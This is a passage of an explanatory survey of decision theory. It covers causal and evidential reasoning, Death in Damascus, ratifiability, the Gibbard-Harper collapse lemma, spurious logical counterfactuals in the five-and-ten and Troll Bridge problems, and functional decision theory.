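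McNamara keeps the standard form of counterfactuals but argues that the classic formulation of CDT neglects how much the meaning of counterfactuals depends on context. People already switch between standards of similarity, as the dispute about the missing safety net showed. On a contextualist theory, what an agent holds fixed can vary with the decision. An agent could hold the laws fixed when betting on the laws, and the past fixed in Newcomb on the past. Elga had said this kind of approach was worth exploring, because his proof assumes a single rule for supposing an act.

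Elga thinks the difficulty is explaining in general how the decision determines which rule applies, especially when one choice combines both kinds of bet. Suppose raising your hand affirms D and forfeits T in Newcomb on the past. You would have reason to hold the laws fixed and reason to hold the past fixed, but you could not do both. A contextualist needs a principle for such a case that doesn't depend on already knowing which act is rational.

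Melissa Fusco appeals instead to the way an agent's beliefs shift with its decision. Elga's proof gives the agent the same probabilities in both problems, but an agent that leans towards raising its hand in one and keeping it down in the other may come to have different beliefs about D and H in each. The two inequalities then need not involve the same probabilities. Shifting beliefs alone still can't help an agent that uses Lewis's counterfactuals to bet on the laws. On his account, "affirming L would win" entails "denying L would win", so denying is at least as good whatever the agent comes to believe. Such an agent would also need a different way of supposing its acts.

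### Leong on choice as a notion from an older ontology

Chris Leong, writing on the forum LessWrong, thinks that counterfactuals confuse people because they take a notion from one ontology and use it in another. In the free-choice ontology, several futures are really open, and asking which option is best means asking which future to bring about. A determinist has given up that ontology but keeps asking the question as if it meant the same thing. On this view, Lewis's miracles and Dorr's altered pasts are attempts to find a substitute for an open future in a deterministic world.

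Leong proposes comparing whole consistent histories, as if from outside the world. Each option is evaluated by a complete history in which the agent takes it, with a past that leads to it and laws that hold throughout. In Ahmed's arm bet, every history in which the agent raises its arm has a past that guarantees it will, and the agent loses $1. In every history in which it keeps its arm down, it gains $1. No option requires a miracle, and the agent never considers a payoff it couldn't receive.

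But many histories contain the same act, so the agent has to decide how much weight to give each. If it weights them by its credences conditional on the act, it has returned to EDT. If it tries to choose histories whose pasts are as alike as possible, it has to specify which similarities count, a question Lewis and Dorr answer differently.

One objection to Leong is that histories with different pasts may not be fair comparisons. In the smoking-lesion problem, for example, someone who compares them would blame smoking for harm that the lesion causes. Someone who already accepts EDT may not mind this, but the outside view gives no new reason to accept EDT.

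Others think that subjective uncertainty is enough to make sense of counterfactuals. Before deciding, the agent doesn't know which option the past and the laws determine, so it can treat each option as open and ask what to expect from taking it, without supposing that several futures are really possible. This explains why a determinist can deliberate, but not what to hold fixed when evaluating a counterfactual, because an agent that raises its arm and one that keeps it down are equally uncertain beforehand, and Ahmed's bets depend on what each should infer about the past.

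Determinism may also be a poor example of an ontological shift. De Blanc's agent had defined its goal in terms of atoms, which its new model does not contain. A new determinist's model still contains its arm, the two bets and the money, so it can describe every option and outcome exactly as before. It has only learned that the laws connect them more tightly than it thought. A compatibilist, who holds that free choice never required several futures to be open under the same past and laws, will say that the agent has lost nothing. Leong's diagnosis fits best if the agent's older notion of an option included that openness. If it did not, the agent can keep its options, but it must still choose whether its counterfactuals will vary the past, the laws or the rules of inference.

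## When deliberating changes the agent's beliefs

An agent can change its own model by deliberating. If it notices that it is leaning towards an act, it gains evidence about whatever is correlated with its choice. Lewis's formula weights each dependency hypothesis by the agent's credence in it. Lewis thought it essential that the agent not condition these credences on the act, in a remark that Neal quotes. But unconditional credences also change during deliberation. In Newcomb's problem, this doesn't affect what a causal agent should do, because taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever its credences are. In other problems, each change can reverse the recommendation.

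### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper retell an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. Death is surprised to see him there, because their appointment is in Aleppo. Not knowing this, the man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there.

In the decision problem *Death in Damascus*, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and going to Aleppo. He knows that Death works from an appointment book, whose entries rest on highly reliable predictions made weeks in advance. He dies if the book names the city where he will be, and otherwise he lives. Suppose survival is worth 1 to him, death is worth 0, and travelling to Aleppo reduces his payoff by 0.1. Let q be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. He trusts the book so completely that his credence that Death will be there always equals q. Under CDT, the expected utility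 of going is (1 − q) − 0.1 = 0.9 − q, and the expected utility of staying is q.

| His credence that he will go | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The more he leans towards Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa. The two options are worth the same only at q = 0.45. At every moment, the counterfactual "if I stayed, I would live" has a definite probability, which depends on how strongly he leans towards leaving.

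EDT avoids this difficulty and recommends staying. Given that he goes, Death is in Aleppo and he has paid for the journey, so going is worth −0.1, while staying is worth 0. Theories that choose a policy instead of an act also recommend staying. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) calls the shift in credences "decision dependence" and uses it to answer Elga's dilemma about determinism.

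### Decisions that survive being made

Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should make only ratifiable decisions. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act still has the highest expected utility under the credences the agent would have after making its final decision. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has decided to take both boxes has a credence of 0.01 that the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes is then worth $11,000 and taking only the opaque box $10,000, so the decision is ratifiable. An agent that has decided to take only the opaque box has a credence of 0.99 that it is full. Taking only that box is then worth $990,000 and taking both $991,000, so the decision is not ratifiable.

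Jeffrey hoped that ratifiability would bring EDT into line with CDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later conceded that it does not always do so, and Joyce argued that the motive for the requirement is causal. Paul Weirich and William Harper had already combined ratifiability with the causal formula in the mid-1980s. They also had the agent suppose the act itself rather than the decision to perform it, because the two can have different results. For example, driving through a flooded stretch of road may be the quickest way home, but deciding to drive through it may leave the car stranded in deep water.

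The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option. If he decides to go, q is 1, so going is worth −0.1 and staying is worth 1. If he decides to stay, q is 0, so staying is worth 0 and going is worth 0.9. He gains a ratifiable option if he can randomise in a way that Death cannot foresee. Suppose a device sends him to Aleppo with a chance of 0.45, and Death, who knows the setting but not the result, goes there with the same chance. If he decides to use the device, q is 0.45, so going, staying and using the device are all worth 0.45, and he has no reason to change his mind.

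Without such a device, he could compare how badly each option fails, using the degrees of ratifiability proposed by Gallow and David Barnett. With two options, the degree for A is the value of A minus the value of B, both calculated on the supposition that the agent does A. Going scores −0.1 − 1 = −1.1 and staying scores 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so he should stay. Jack Spencer objects that in some problems this rule forbids an option the agent is going to take, even though, given what taking it reveals, that option has better prospects than any other.

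### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process that takes time. The agent values its options by its current credences, becomes more confident that it will take the better one, and repeats this until nothing changes. A rule that John Nash used in game theory fixes the size of each step. With this rule, a man who starts at q = 0.2 moves to 0.43, then to 0.44, and on towards 0.45. One who starts at 0.9 drops to 0.50, then to 0.47, and also approaches 0.45. In an appendix to William Harper's *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022), Skyrms proves that in problems like this one, any smooth, continuous process that always moves the agent towards the better act ends at the balance point, if the agent does not start out certain of what it will do.

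Frank Arntzenius and Joyce both hold that in unstable problems, rational deliberation can end in a probability for each act instead of a single choice. They accept that the agent may regret whichever act follows. Arntzenius counts the regret against the act, while Joyce does not.

An equilibrium of this kind doesn't determine which city the man should choose, because at q = 0.45 the two are equally good. Joyce replies that he may simply pick one, as long as his act seems optimal given what he knows when he picks. It need not seem optimal given what he learns by picking. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject this because they think deliberation should settle on an option. Their objection has some force, since the man's credences stop supporting his choice as soon as he knows which city he has picked.

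The resting point can also depend on where deliberation begins. In Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. She may have a brain lesion that makes people murderous and ruins their aim. In Joyce's version, shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −30 with it, and not shooting is worth 0. People with the lesion shoot 80% of the time, and others 10%. If Mary's credence in the lesion is 0.2, shooting is worth 10 − 40 × 0.2 = 2, so it is initially the better option under CDT. But given that she shoots, her credence in the lesion would be about 0.67, making shooting worth about −17.

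Sona Ghosh, who ran the calculations for Harper, found that Mary's probability of shooting settles at about 0.32 if she starts with a credence of 0.2 in the lesion, at 0.17 if she starts with 0.4, and at zero if she starts with 0.7. This variation is less arbitrary than it looks, because a higher initial credence makes shooting a stronger sign of the lesion, so Mary has different evidence in each run. The dependence on the update rule is more troubling. Under Nash's rule, with the first set of numbers, Mary's probability of shooting ends up alternating between 0.07 and 0.86. It converges only if each successive step is smaller, and CDT doesn't specify how fast an agent should revise its opinion of what it will do.

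Harper also reports that Joyce's conditions force Mary to choose a randomised act even though all her options are equally good, but this result comes from a rounding error. The equation for the randomised act is a weighted average of the equations for the other two acts, so the conditions allow many solutions, including one in which she never randomises.

### Ahmed's coin

In Ahmed's objection, travel is free and Death predicts perfectly, except that he cannot foresee how a coin will land. The man may go, stay, or pay a small fee to let a fair coin decide. He is certain to die if he chooses a city himself, but has an even chance of living if he uses the coin. At the deliberative equilibrium, however, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so CDT values going and staying at 0.5 each and the coin at 0.5 minus the fee. CDT therefore recommends against paying any fee for the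 coin.

Joyce accepts this advice, as Harper explains. The man knows that whichever act he picks will kill him and that the other would save him. Until he picks, he cannot tell which is which, so by his current evidence each city already offers an even chance of survival, and the fee would buy him nothing. Joyce adds that the man should pay if someone offers him the coin earlier, as a way to avoid the choice. At that point he can predict his later pick like any other event, and he can predict that it will kill him.

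The reply is consistent, but it requires the man to treat his chance of survival as one half while he is certain that nobody who picks for himself survives. Harper, who long defended ratifiability, says Joyce has nearly persuaded him to stop requiring it, but he would still be unwilling to pick either city against a perfect predictor.

### An offer that loses money

Someone could profit from an agent that values a choice differently beforehand than when making it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be correct. The buyer cannot randomise in a way the seller can't predict.

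A buyer who pays $1 for a box has a 25% chance of finding $3 in it, for an average return of 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25, so under EDT the buyer should decline. The causal buyer reasons from what is already in the boxes. Since the seller predicted at most one purchase, at least one box is full, and the buyer's credences that each box is full must add up to at least 1. At least one box therefore has a credence of ½ or more, and the causal buyer buys it for an expected gain of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. Deliberating to equilibrium does not help, because even if the two boxes became equally attractive, buying either would still seem to gain at least $0.50.

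Now suppose the boxes go on sale on Tuesday. The seller has already made her prediction, and on Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes. He expects to buy one and lose $0.25 on average, so under CDT he should pay. He then loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have lost nothing by declining both offers. An evidential agent on Monday would also pay if it expected to follow CDT on Tuesday, so the loss results from the choice CDT recommends on Tuesday.

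A causal theorist could deny that anyone can predict a causal agent well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.20 in a box instead of $3. The causal buyer then expects a net gain of at least $0.10 from one of the boxes, while the seller expects to pay out 0.4 × $2.20 = $0.88 for each $1 box she sells. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and she has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. Tossing a coin doesn't protect every causal agent, because CDT never strictly prefers tossing one, and a seller who sees the buyer toss a coin could empty both boxes.

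One can also defend the buyer's change of mind. Causal theorists already accept a similar change in Newcomb's problem, because an agent can no longer influence the prediction once the predictor has examined the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction before Monday. This is a good reply, because the buyer's situation is the same on both days, except that he treats the purchase as something to predict on Monday and something to choose on Tuesday.

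Ratifiability gives no answer here, because a buyer who has settled on one box would rather have the other, and one who has settled on buying nothing would expect both to be full. A more promising amendment lets the buyer keep several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. The first box is probably empty on some of these distributions and the second is probably empty on others, so he buys nothing. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. However, he must sometimes refuse both of two complementary bets, and some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept one of them. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the offer a "devastating counterexample" to CDT in its orthodox form, which does not rule out amendments like this one.

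### The collapse lemma

Egan thinks Mary should not shoot, and that CDT goes wrong by relying on her present opinion of her aim. If she shoots, she will learn that she has, and will then think she probably has the lesion. He proposes that agents evaluate an act using the credences they would have in counterfactuals about it after learning that they had performed it. These later credences rest on more evidence, so it seems sensible to defer to them. Egan accepts that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, and wants a theory that recommends taking both boxes but not shooting.

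A short proof, which Gibbard and Harper gave in 1978, stands in his way. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, brings it to bear on his argument. The proof assumes that the agent's credences obey the laws of probability, that the agent learns exactly that it has performed a, and that it responds by conditionalization. It also assumes strong centering, the principle that every world is nearer to itself than any other world is. If a is in fact true, "if a were the case, s would be" is then true exactly when s is true. Let Cr be the agent's credence before acting:

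1. After the agent learns a, its credence in a □→ s is Cr(a □→ s | a).
2. By the definition of conditional probability, this equals Cr((a □→ s) and a) / Cr(a).
3. By strong centering, "a □→ s, and a" is true in the same worlds as "s and a", so the fraction equals Cr(s and a) / Cr(a).
4. That is Cr(s | a), the probability that EDT uses.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem initially has a credence of 0.5 in "if I took one box, I would get a million." After it takes one box, its credence in that counterfactual is 0.99. Egan's rule therefore gives every act the same value as EDT does, and it recommends taking one box.

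CDT and EDT remain different theories, because the lemma does not make the agent's earlier credence of 0.5 equal to 0.99. The lemma also applies only to counterfactuals about the act the agent performs. After taking one box, the agent is 99% confident that it would have got $1,001,000 by taking both. Ratifiability makes this kind of comparison, evaluating both acts on the supposition of the same choice, so it still favours taking both boxes. Egan's rule evaluates each act on a different supposition.

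Rejecting strong centering would block the third step, and some philosophers reject it. Without it, "if I tossed this coin, it would land heads" may be false even when I toss the coin and it lands heads. Using Lewis's chances does not avoid the problem either. When Fusco replaces "s would result" with "the chance of s would be such and such", the same steps turn the agent's later credence into its estimate of the chance of s given that it performs a.

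A causal theorist can also accept the lemma and use it to object to Egan's theory. If his rule is just EDT, then his appeal to better-informed credences repeats the argument for one-boxing, which causal theorists have already rejected. This objection answers Egan's theory but doesn't explain why an agent should ignore what it is about to learn, which was his question.

Fusco prefers to deny that agents should always revise their credences about counterfactuals by conditionalization. She compares counterfactuals with claims about what might be so. Someone who comes to accept that it might rain should give rain a credence above zero, but conditionalization can never raise a credence from zero. In her view, a counterfactual about chances likewise directly determines what an agent should believe. If the agent is certain that a would give s a chance of 0.1, and it performs a, its credence in s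 should be 0.1, whatever conditionalization implies.

Fusco (2024), in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, traces the conflict to the order in which an agent divides and averages. The agent in the earlier example gives equal credence to two hypotheses, one on which its chances of acting and of staying healthy are both 0.9 and one on which both are 0.1. The causal agent divides the chance of both acting and staying healthy by the chance of acting under each hypothesis, which gives 0.9 and 0.1, and then averages the results to get 0.5. The evidential agent averages first and then divides, which gives 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Conditionalization also averages first, so a causal agent that learns by conditionalization chooses on the basis of 0.5 while knowing that its credence that it will stay healthy will be 0.82 as soon as it has acted.

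In a longer treatment, *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma* (2022), Fusco also questions whether the agent should trust its later credence. Suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is probably full and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. Taking both boxes is a sign that the opaque box is empty, but by the evidence the agent had when it chose, that sign is misleading. The agent has given its later self misleading evidence for a small gain, so it has no reason to defer to that later self's beliefs. This would explain why a causal agent can foresee its later opinion and still disregard it. But with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, nearly all the agents who take both boxes find the opaque one empty, and their later credences are more accurate than the ones they acted on.

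## When the agent can reason about its own decision procedure

An agent that believes in determinism can still suppose that it acts differently, if it lets the past or the laws of nature vary. Varying them doesn't help if the agent is a computer program whose world-model includes its own code, because the output of a deterministic program on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the program takes one box, "this program takes both boxes" is false in the way that a wrong sum is false. Proponents of functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, accept this. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* reproduces a passage in which they compare a world where a decision function gives a different output to a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336.

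Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible if-clause a counterpossible. When the impossibility is logical or mathematical, people who study artificial agents often call it a logical counterfactual. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that functional decision theory needs an account of counterpossibles and that its proponents admit they lack a satisfactory one. Other theories face the same difficulty, because an impossible supposition is a problem for all three readings of "if I did this".

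### Three readings of an impossible supposition

On the nearest-world accounts of Stalnaker and Lewis, every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent) is true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates this with the supposition that Hobbes had squared the circle. On these accounts, "we would have been surprised" and "sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" are both true, although only the first seems right.

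Some philosophers add impossible worlds, as Williamson and Sandgren did for bets on the laws of nature. Huang and Wen sort worlds into two main regions. Logic-normal worlds obey classical logic even if they violate truths about what things are, so someone who supposes that gold had atomic number 50 can still infer that it would be a metal. In anti-logical worlds, sentences can have any combination of truth values, so "A" can be true while "A or B" is false.

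Huang and Wen do not discuss decisions, but their division helps show what a self-modelling agent would have to settle. If the agent keeps all of arithmetic, the supposition that its program gives a different output is contradictory and belongs in the anti-logical region, where almost anything may follow. The agent can instead give up enough arithmetic to make the supposition consistent and go on reasoning classically, but it has to know which parts to give up. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask much the same question about a program that outputs something it doesn't, and they are unsure whether the question has a meaningful answer.

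An intervention avoids the contradiction by deleting the rule that produces the act. But this requires a model that represents the act as a single variable, while an accurate model of a machine contains transistors. Soares and Fallenstein worry that a simpler model could leave out something important, such as the possibility that some choices might take so much computation that the machine overheats.

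The agent must also decide which variable in its model to set. If it sets only its physical act, a second machine running the same code keeps its old output, so the model contains two runs of the same deterministic program that give different outputs. If it sets the output of the algorithm, it needs to know what else would change. Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent would recognise its own algorithm written in another programming language, or handle an opponent that copies it 80% of the time.

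EDT has a simpler problem, because conditioning on an option that the agent is certain it won't take means dividing by zero. Lewis's reply, that a rational agent never becomes quite that certain, doesn't work here. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that an ordinary probability function gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so a deterministic agent that knows its own code must be certain of its own act. A more realistic agent can't work out every logical truth, but it might still work out what it will do.

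### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong even in a very simple decision. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. A "universe" program pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. The agent has its own code and the universe program's code. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

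One would expect the agent to find no such proof. But let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable and the agent searches long enough to find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5.
2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false.
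3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, concerns how far a mathematical system can trust its own proofs. It applies to systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to reason about programs. One might expect such a system to accept, for every sentence, that if it can prove the sentence then the sentence is true. Löb showed that it can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway:

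Prov(Prov(P) → P) → Prov(P)

where Prov means "the system can prove". The first three steps do not establish P. They establish only that a proof of P would make P true, and the theorem turns that into an actual proof.

The agent has made no logical mistake. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is true, but only because the agent takes the 5, and "if I take the 10, I get 1,000" is true for the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant call such statements spurious counterfactuals. More reasoning doesn't help, because reasoning led the agent to the proof, and it never takes the 10, so it never observes the payoff. In terms of the three tests, taking the 10 is impossible in the agent's model, and the model doesn't fix a single payoff for it.

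Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is slightly rigged, because it takes the 5 when it finds a suitable proof and the 10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what its options pay, starting with the shortest, and act on the first one it found. It would take the 10, because the legitimate proof is very short. But replacing the universe program with a more convoluted one that provably pays the same amounts makes the legitimate proof longer and hardly lengthens the spurious one. The agent then takes the 5, so its choice fails the stability test.

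A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* thinks there is no deep puzzle here. The commenter attributes the trouble to using the "if" of logic where a decision needs the "if" of counterfactuals, and isn't surprised that this sometimes fails. This seems right as a diagnosis. The agent could pass the test by treating its act as an intervention and leaving the universe program alone, but it would still have to decide what to set when the world contains other runs of its program.

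People choose correctly without such a theory. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would take the $5 only if she were blind. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this absurd prediction is harmless because it concerns the worse option. The formal agent's absurd prediction concerns the better option.

### Uncertainty about one's own act

One natural remedy is to make sure the agent is never certain what it will do. It may know its code perfectly, but it can't be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. EDT can then condition on each possible action without dividing by zero.

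The conditional probabilities can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but a damaged agent would go on to make mistakes that lose it 50. Conditional on going right, the agent expects 10 − 50 = −40. It therefore goes left, which keeps it true that only damage would send it right. An undamaged agent that chose the right path would get 10. A little uncertainty doesn't remove the spurious proof either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%.

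*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* objects more generally that an agent shouldn't infer how good an option is from having chosen it. The agent on the path makes the reverse inference, concluding that an option is bad from what choosing it would reveal.

### Acting against proofs about oneself

Another remedy, the chicken rule, requires the agent to immediately take any option it proves it won't take. If its logic is consistent, the agent will never find such a proof, because taking the option would make the conclusion false. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof of P would let the agent prove that it won't take the 10, and the rule would then make it take the 10. So with this rule and a long enough search, the spurious proof can't exist. In the EDT version, the agent must take any option to which it assigns a probability of zero.

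Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that gets similar protection without a separate rule. It looks for a proof that some option leads to the best outcome, then, if it finds none, for a proof that some option leads to the second best, and so on. Suppose it advises a program whose options are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but whose code always outputs Low. Anything follows from a falsehood, so "if the program outputs Med, it gets 3" is provable. The procedure may then recommend Med, because the spurious statement makes an untaken option look better than it is. This can't happen when the procedure advises itself, because if it recommended an option that it provably never takes, it would take that option, which contradicts the proof.

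### Random exploration

An agent can also learn about its options by trying them. In epsilon-exploration, it takes each option at random with a small probability, so it eventually gains experience with all of them. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and make its ordinary decisions without using what it learned.

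The objection is that exploration shows what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. In their example, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A theft that results from random exploration might go well for the agent, since the interviewer can't foresee it and may not think it worth punishing. If the agent were disposed to steal on purpose, the interviewer would see this in the code and reject it. The agent's records would suggest that stealing is beneficial, but they would cover only random thefts, not deliberate ones. The same difference separates the two experiments that MacDermott and colleagues described, in which an experimenter assigns either acts or decision rules. Exploration provides evidence about acts, which suits CDT, but the would-be guard needs evidence about decision rules.

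### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

An agent with limited time doesn't know everything that follows from its code. It could be uncertain about its own output the way a person is uncertain about the millionth digit of pi. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. A logical inductor handles it by running something like a betting market, in which simple programs trade on mathematical claims and the prices serve as probabilities.

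The agent can value an option by the price of bets on the option's payoff that count only if the agent takes it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how a rich trader can corrupt these prices. In the case of the two bills, the trader would bet accurately on what the 5 pays and bet the rest of its money that the 10 pays nothing. The agent believes the prices and takes the 5. The bets about the 10 then lapse because their condition is false, so the trader loses no money and can do the same in the next round. As when a proof misled the agent, the claim about the untaken option is never tested. Exploration would settle some of these bets, but it would also bring in the security guard's problem.

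### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule prevents one kind of spurious proof but makes another possible. Abram Demski presents the problem, which rests on results by Sam Eisenstat, as a story about an agent that wants to cross a bridge. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10.

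The agent is an evidential one with the chicken rule. If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses, and if it gives staying a probability of zero, it stays. In every other case, it takes the option with the higher expected utility, and it stays if they are equal. It is certain of everything its logic proves. The troll counts the first clause as the dumb reason. Let B be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

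1. Suppose that B is provable. The agent is then certain that crossing brings −10, and staying brings 0.
2. Suppose also that it crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected utility, so it must have given crossing a probability of zero. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and it gets −10.
3. So if B is provable, B is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent is therefore certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it doesn't cross. But if its logic is consistent, the dumb reason never arises, and an agent that simply crossed would have got 10.

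A more sensible agent would weigh the risk. Let p be its credence that it would be crossing for the dumb reason. Crossing is then worth 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p, so the agent should cross if p is below one half. The evidential agent can't weigh the risk this way, because the proof raises p to 1. It would stay put even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit, since step 2 requires only that the loss be worse than staying.

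### Is the agent's reasoning faulty?

In an earlier version of the problem, the agent acts only on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. This makes its refusal to cross excusable, though its confidence that crossing would cause an explosion is still strange. The evidential agent doesn't have this excuse, because it is supposed to be able to take calculated risks.

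Some people think the agent's reasoning is still sound, because the agent reaches the same conclusion about itself that an outside observer would. An observer who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic had gone wrong and expect an explosion.

The usual reply is that a good prediction for an observer can be a bad counterfactual for the deciding agent. Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion. An inconsistency in the agent's logic would cause both the crossing and the explosion, just as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The agent avoids crossing because of what crossing would reveal. Demski has defended EDT in ordinary lesion cases but thinks those defences fail here.

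He also gives an analogy from chess. A player sees that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. She reflects that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she decides against it. She could reasonably distrust a queen sacrifice when she can't see where it leads, but she has no good reason to infer that she would bungle a winning line from having started it. The agent at the bridge makes a worse mistake, because it has no prior reason to think that crossing is dumb, and its only support for that belief is the proof that begins by assuming that the agent can prove it.

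Critics of the evidential agent have the better case. The agent passes up 10 to avoid a negligible loss, whatever the odds, so it isn't responding to risk. If it treated crossing as an intervention and held p fixed, it would cross whenever p was low enough.

Real agents can prove only finitely many things, so some readers doubt that Löb's theorem applies to them. Demski answers that the agent only has to respect the proofs it can see and eventually find this one. He says a logical inductor that explores might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 per crossing, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. Such an agent could try to avoid the proof by limiting how long it thinks, but the proof is short, so it would have to stop thinking while its other beliefs were still unreliable.

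### Attempts to define logical counterfactuals

Scott Garrabrant once suggested using proof length to determine what payoff an option would bring. If a short proof leads from "I take this option" to one payoff, and only much longer proofs lead to any other, the criterion selects the first payoff. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that takes a certain action if the theory it uses is inconsistent, in which case it receives nothing. Garrabrant's criterion then implies that the action would bring nothing, but the short proof shows only what would follow if the theory were inconsistent. The criterion in effect generalises the chicken rule, and Troll Bridge began as another objection to it.

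*Operationalizing FDT* considers ways to define a graph of logical dependence between computations, which an agent could use much as it uses a causal graph. Some of these require the agent to pretend not to know facts it has already worked out. One proposal avoids this by using heuristic arguments, which support mathematical claims without proving them. It connects two computations when the arguments about them share information. An agent that already knows its own output could then still consider what depends on it. However, nobody has checked whether the resulting graphs match what people mean by logical dependence, so the proposal can't yet be trusted to give the right answer at the troll's bridge.

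*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* instead sets logical counterfactuals aside. It relies on a practical standard for when two algorithms are the same and doesn't try to define this in the abstract. That standard may be enough when the agent and its copy clearly run the same code, but it doesn't explain what an agent supposes when it considers an output it won't give.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses a related problem. An agent's surroundings may include other agents that use the same method of prediction, so its model of them has to contain that method. The paper proves that such a predictor can exist, given an idealised oracle that answers questions about the predictor's own output. A world-model can therefore include the agent's way of reasoning without contradiction. This consistency is not enough for a decision, though, because if the model makes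 the agent certain of its act, the probabilities conditional on every other act are still undefined.

The five-and-ten problem seems easy to a designer outside it, who can insert a program that takes the 5, then one that takes the 10, and compare the payoffs. Each program does what its code says, so the designer never supposes anything impossible. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the designer has already solved most of the problem by dividing the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole in it. The agent inside the problem has one program with one output, and it can't observe what payoff a different output would bring.

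## Choosing a policy instead of an act

The designer in the five-and-ten problem compares whole programs, while the agent compares single acts. Some decision theorists think the agent should deliberate more like the designer, by asking which policy or algorithm would be best to have and then doing what it prescribes.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, ask an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to choose the output that would lead to the best outcome. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) sums this up as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported their research.) Functional decision theory (FDT) values an option a as

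U(a) = Σ P(O | do(F(x) = a)) · V(O)

Here F(x) is the output of the agent's decision function when the agent has observed x. The formula uses a logical intervention, so setting this output also changes everything that depends on it, including accurate predictions of it and the outputs of other machines that compute the same function.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that work out the same sum. They give the same answer, though neither affects the other. But if both calculators happen to be pink, repainting one would leave the other pink.

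In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function. If the function outputs "one box", the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so FDT gives the options the same values as EDT does and recommends taking one box. In the smoking-lesion problem, the lesion isn't a prediction of the agent's choice, so FDT holds its probability fixed and recommends smoking, as CDT does.

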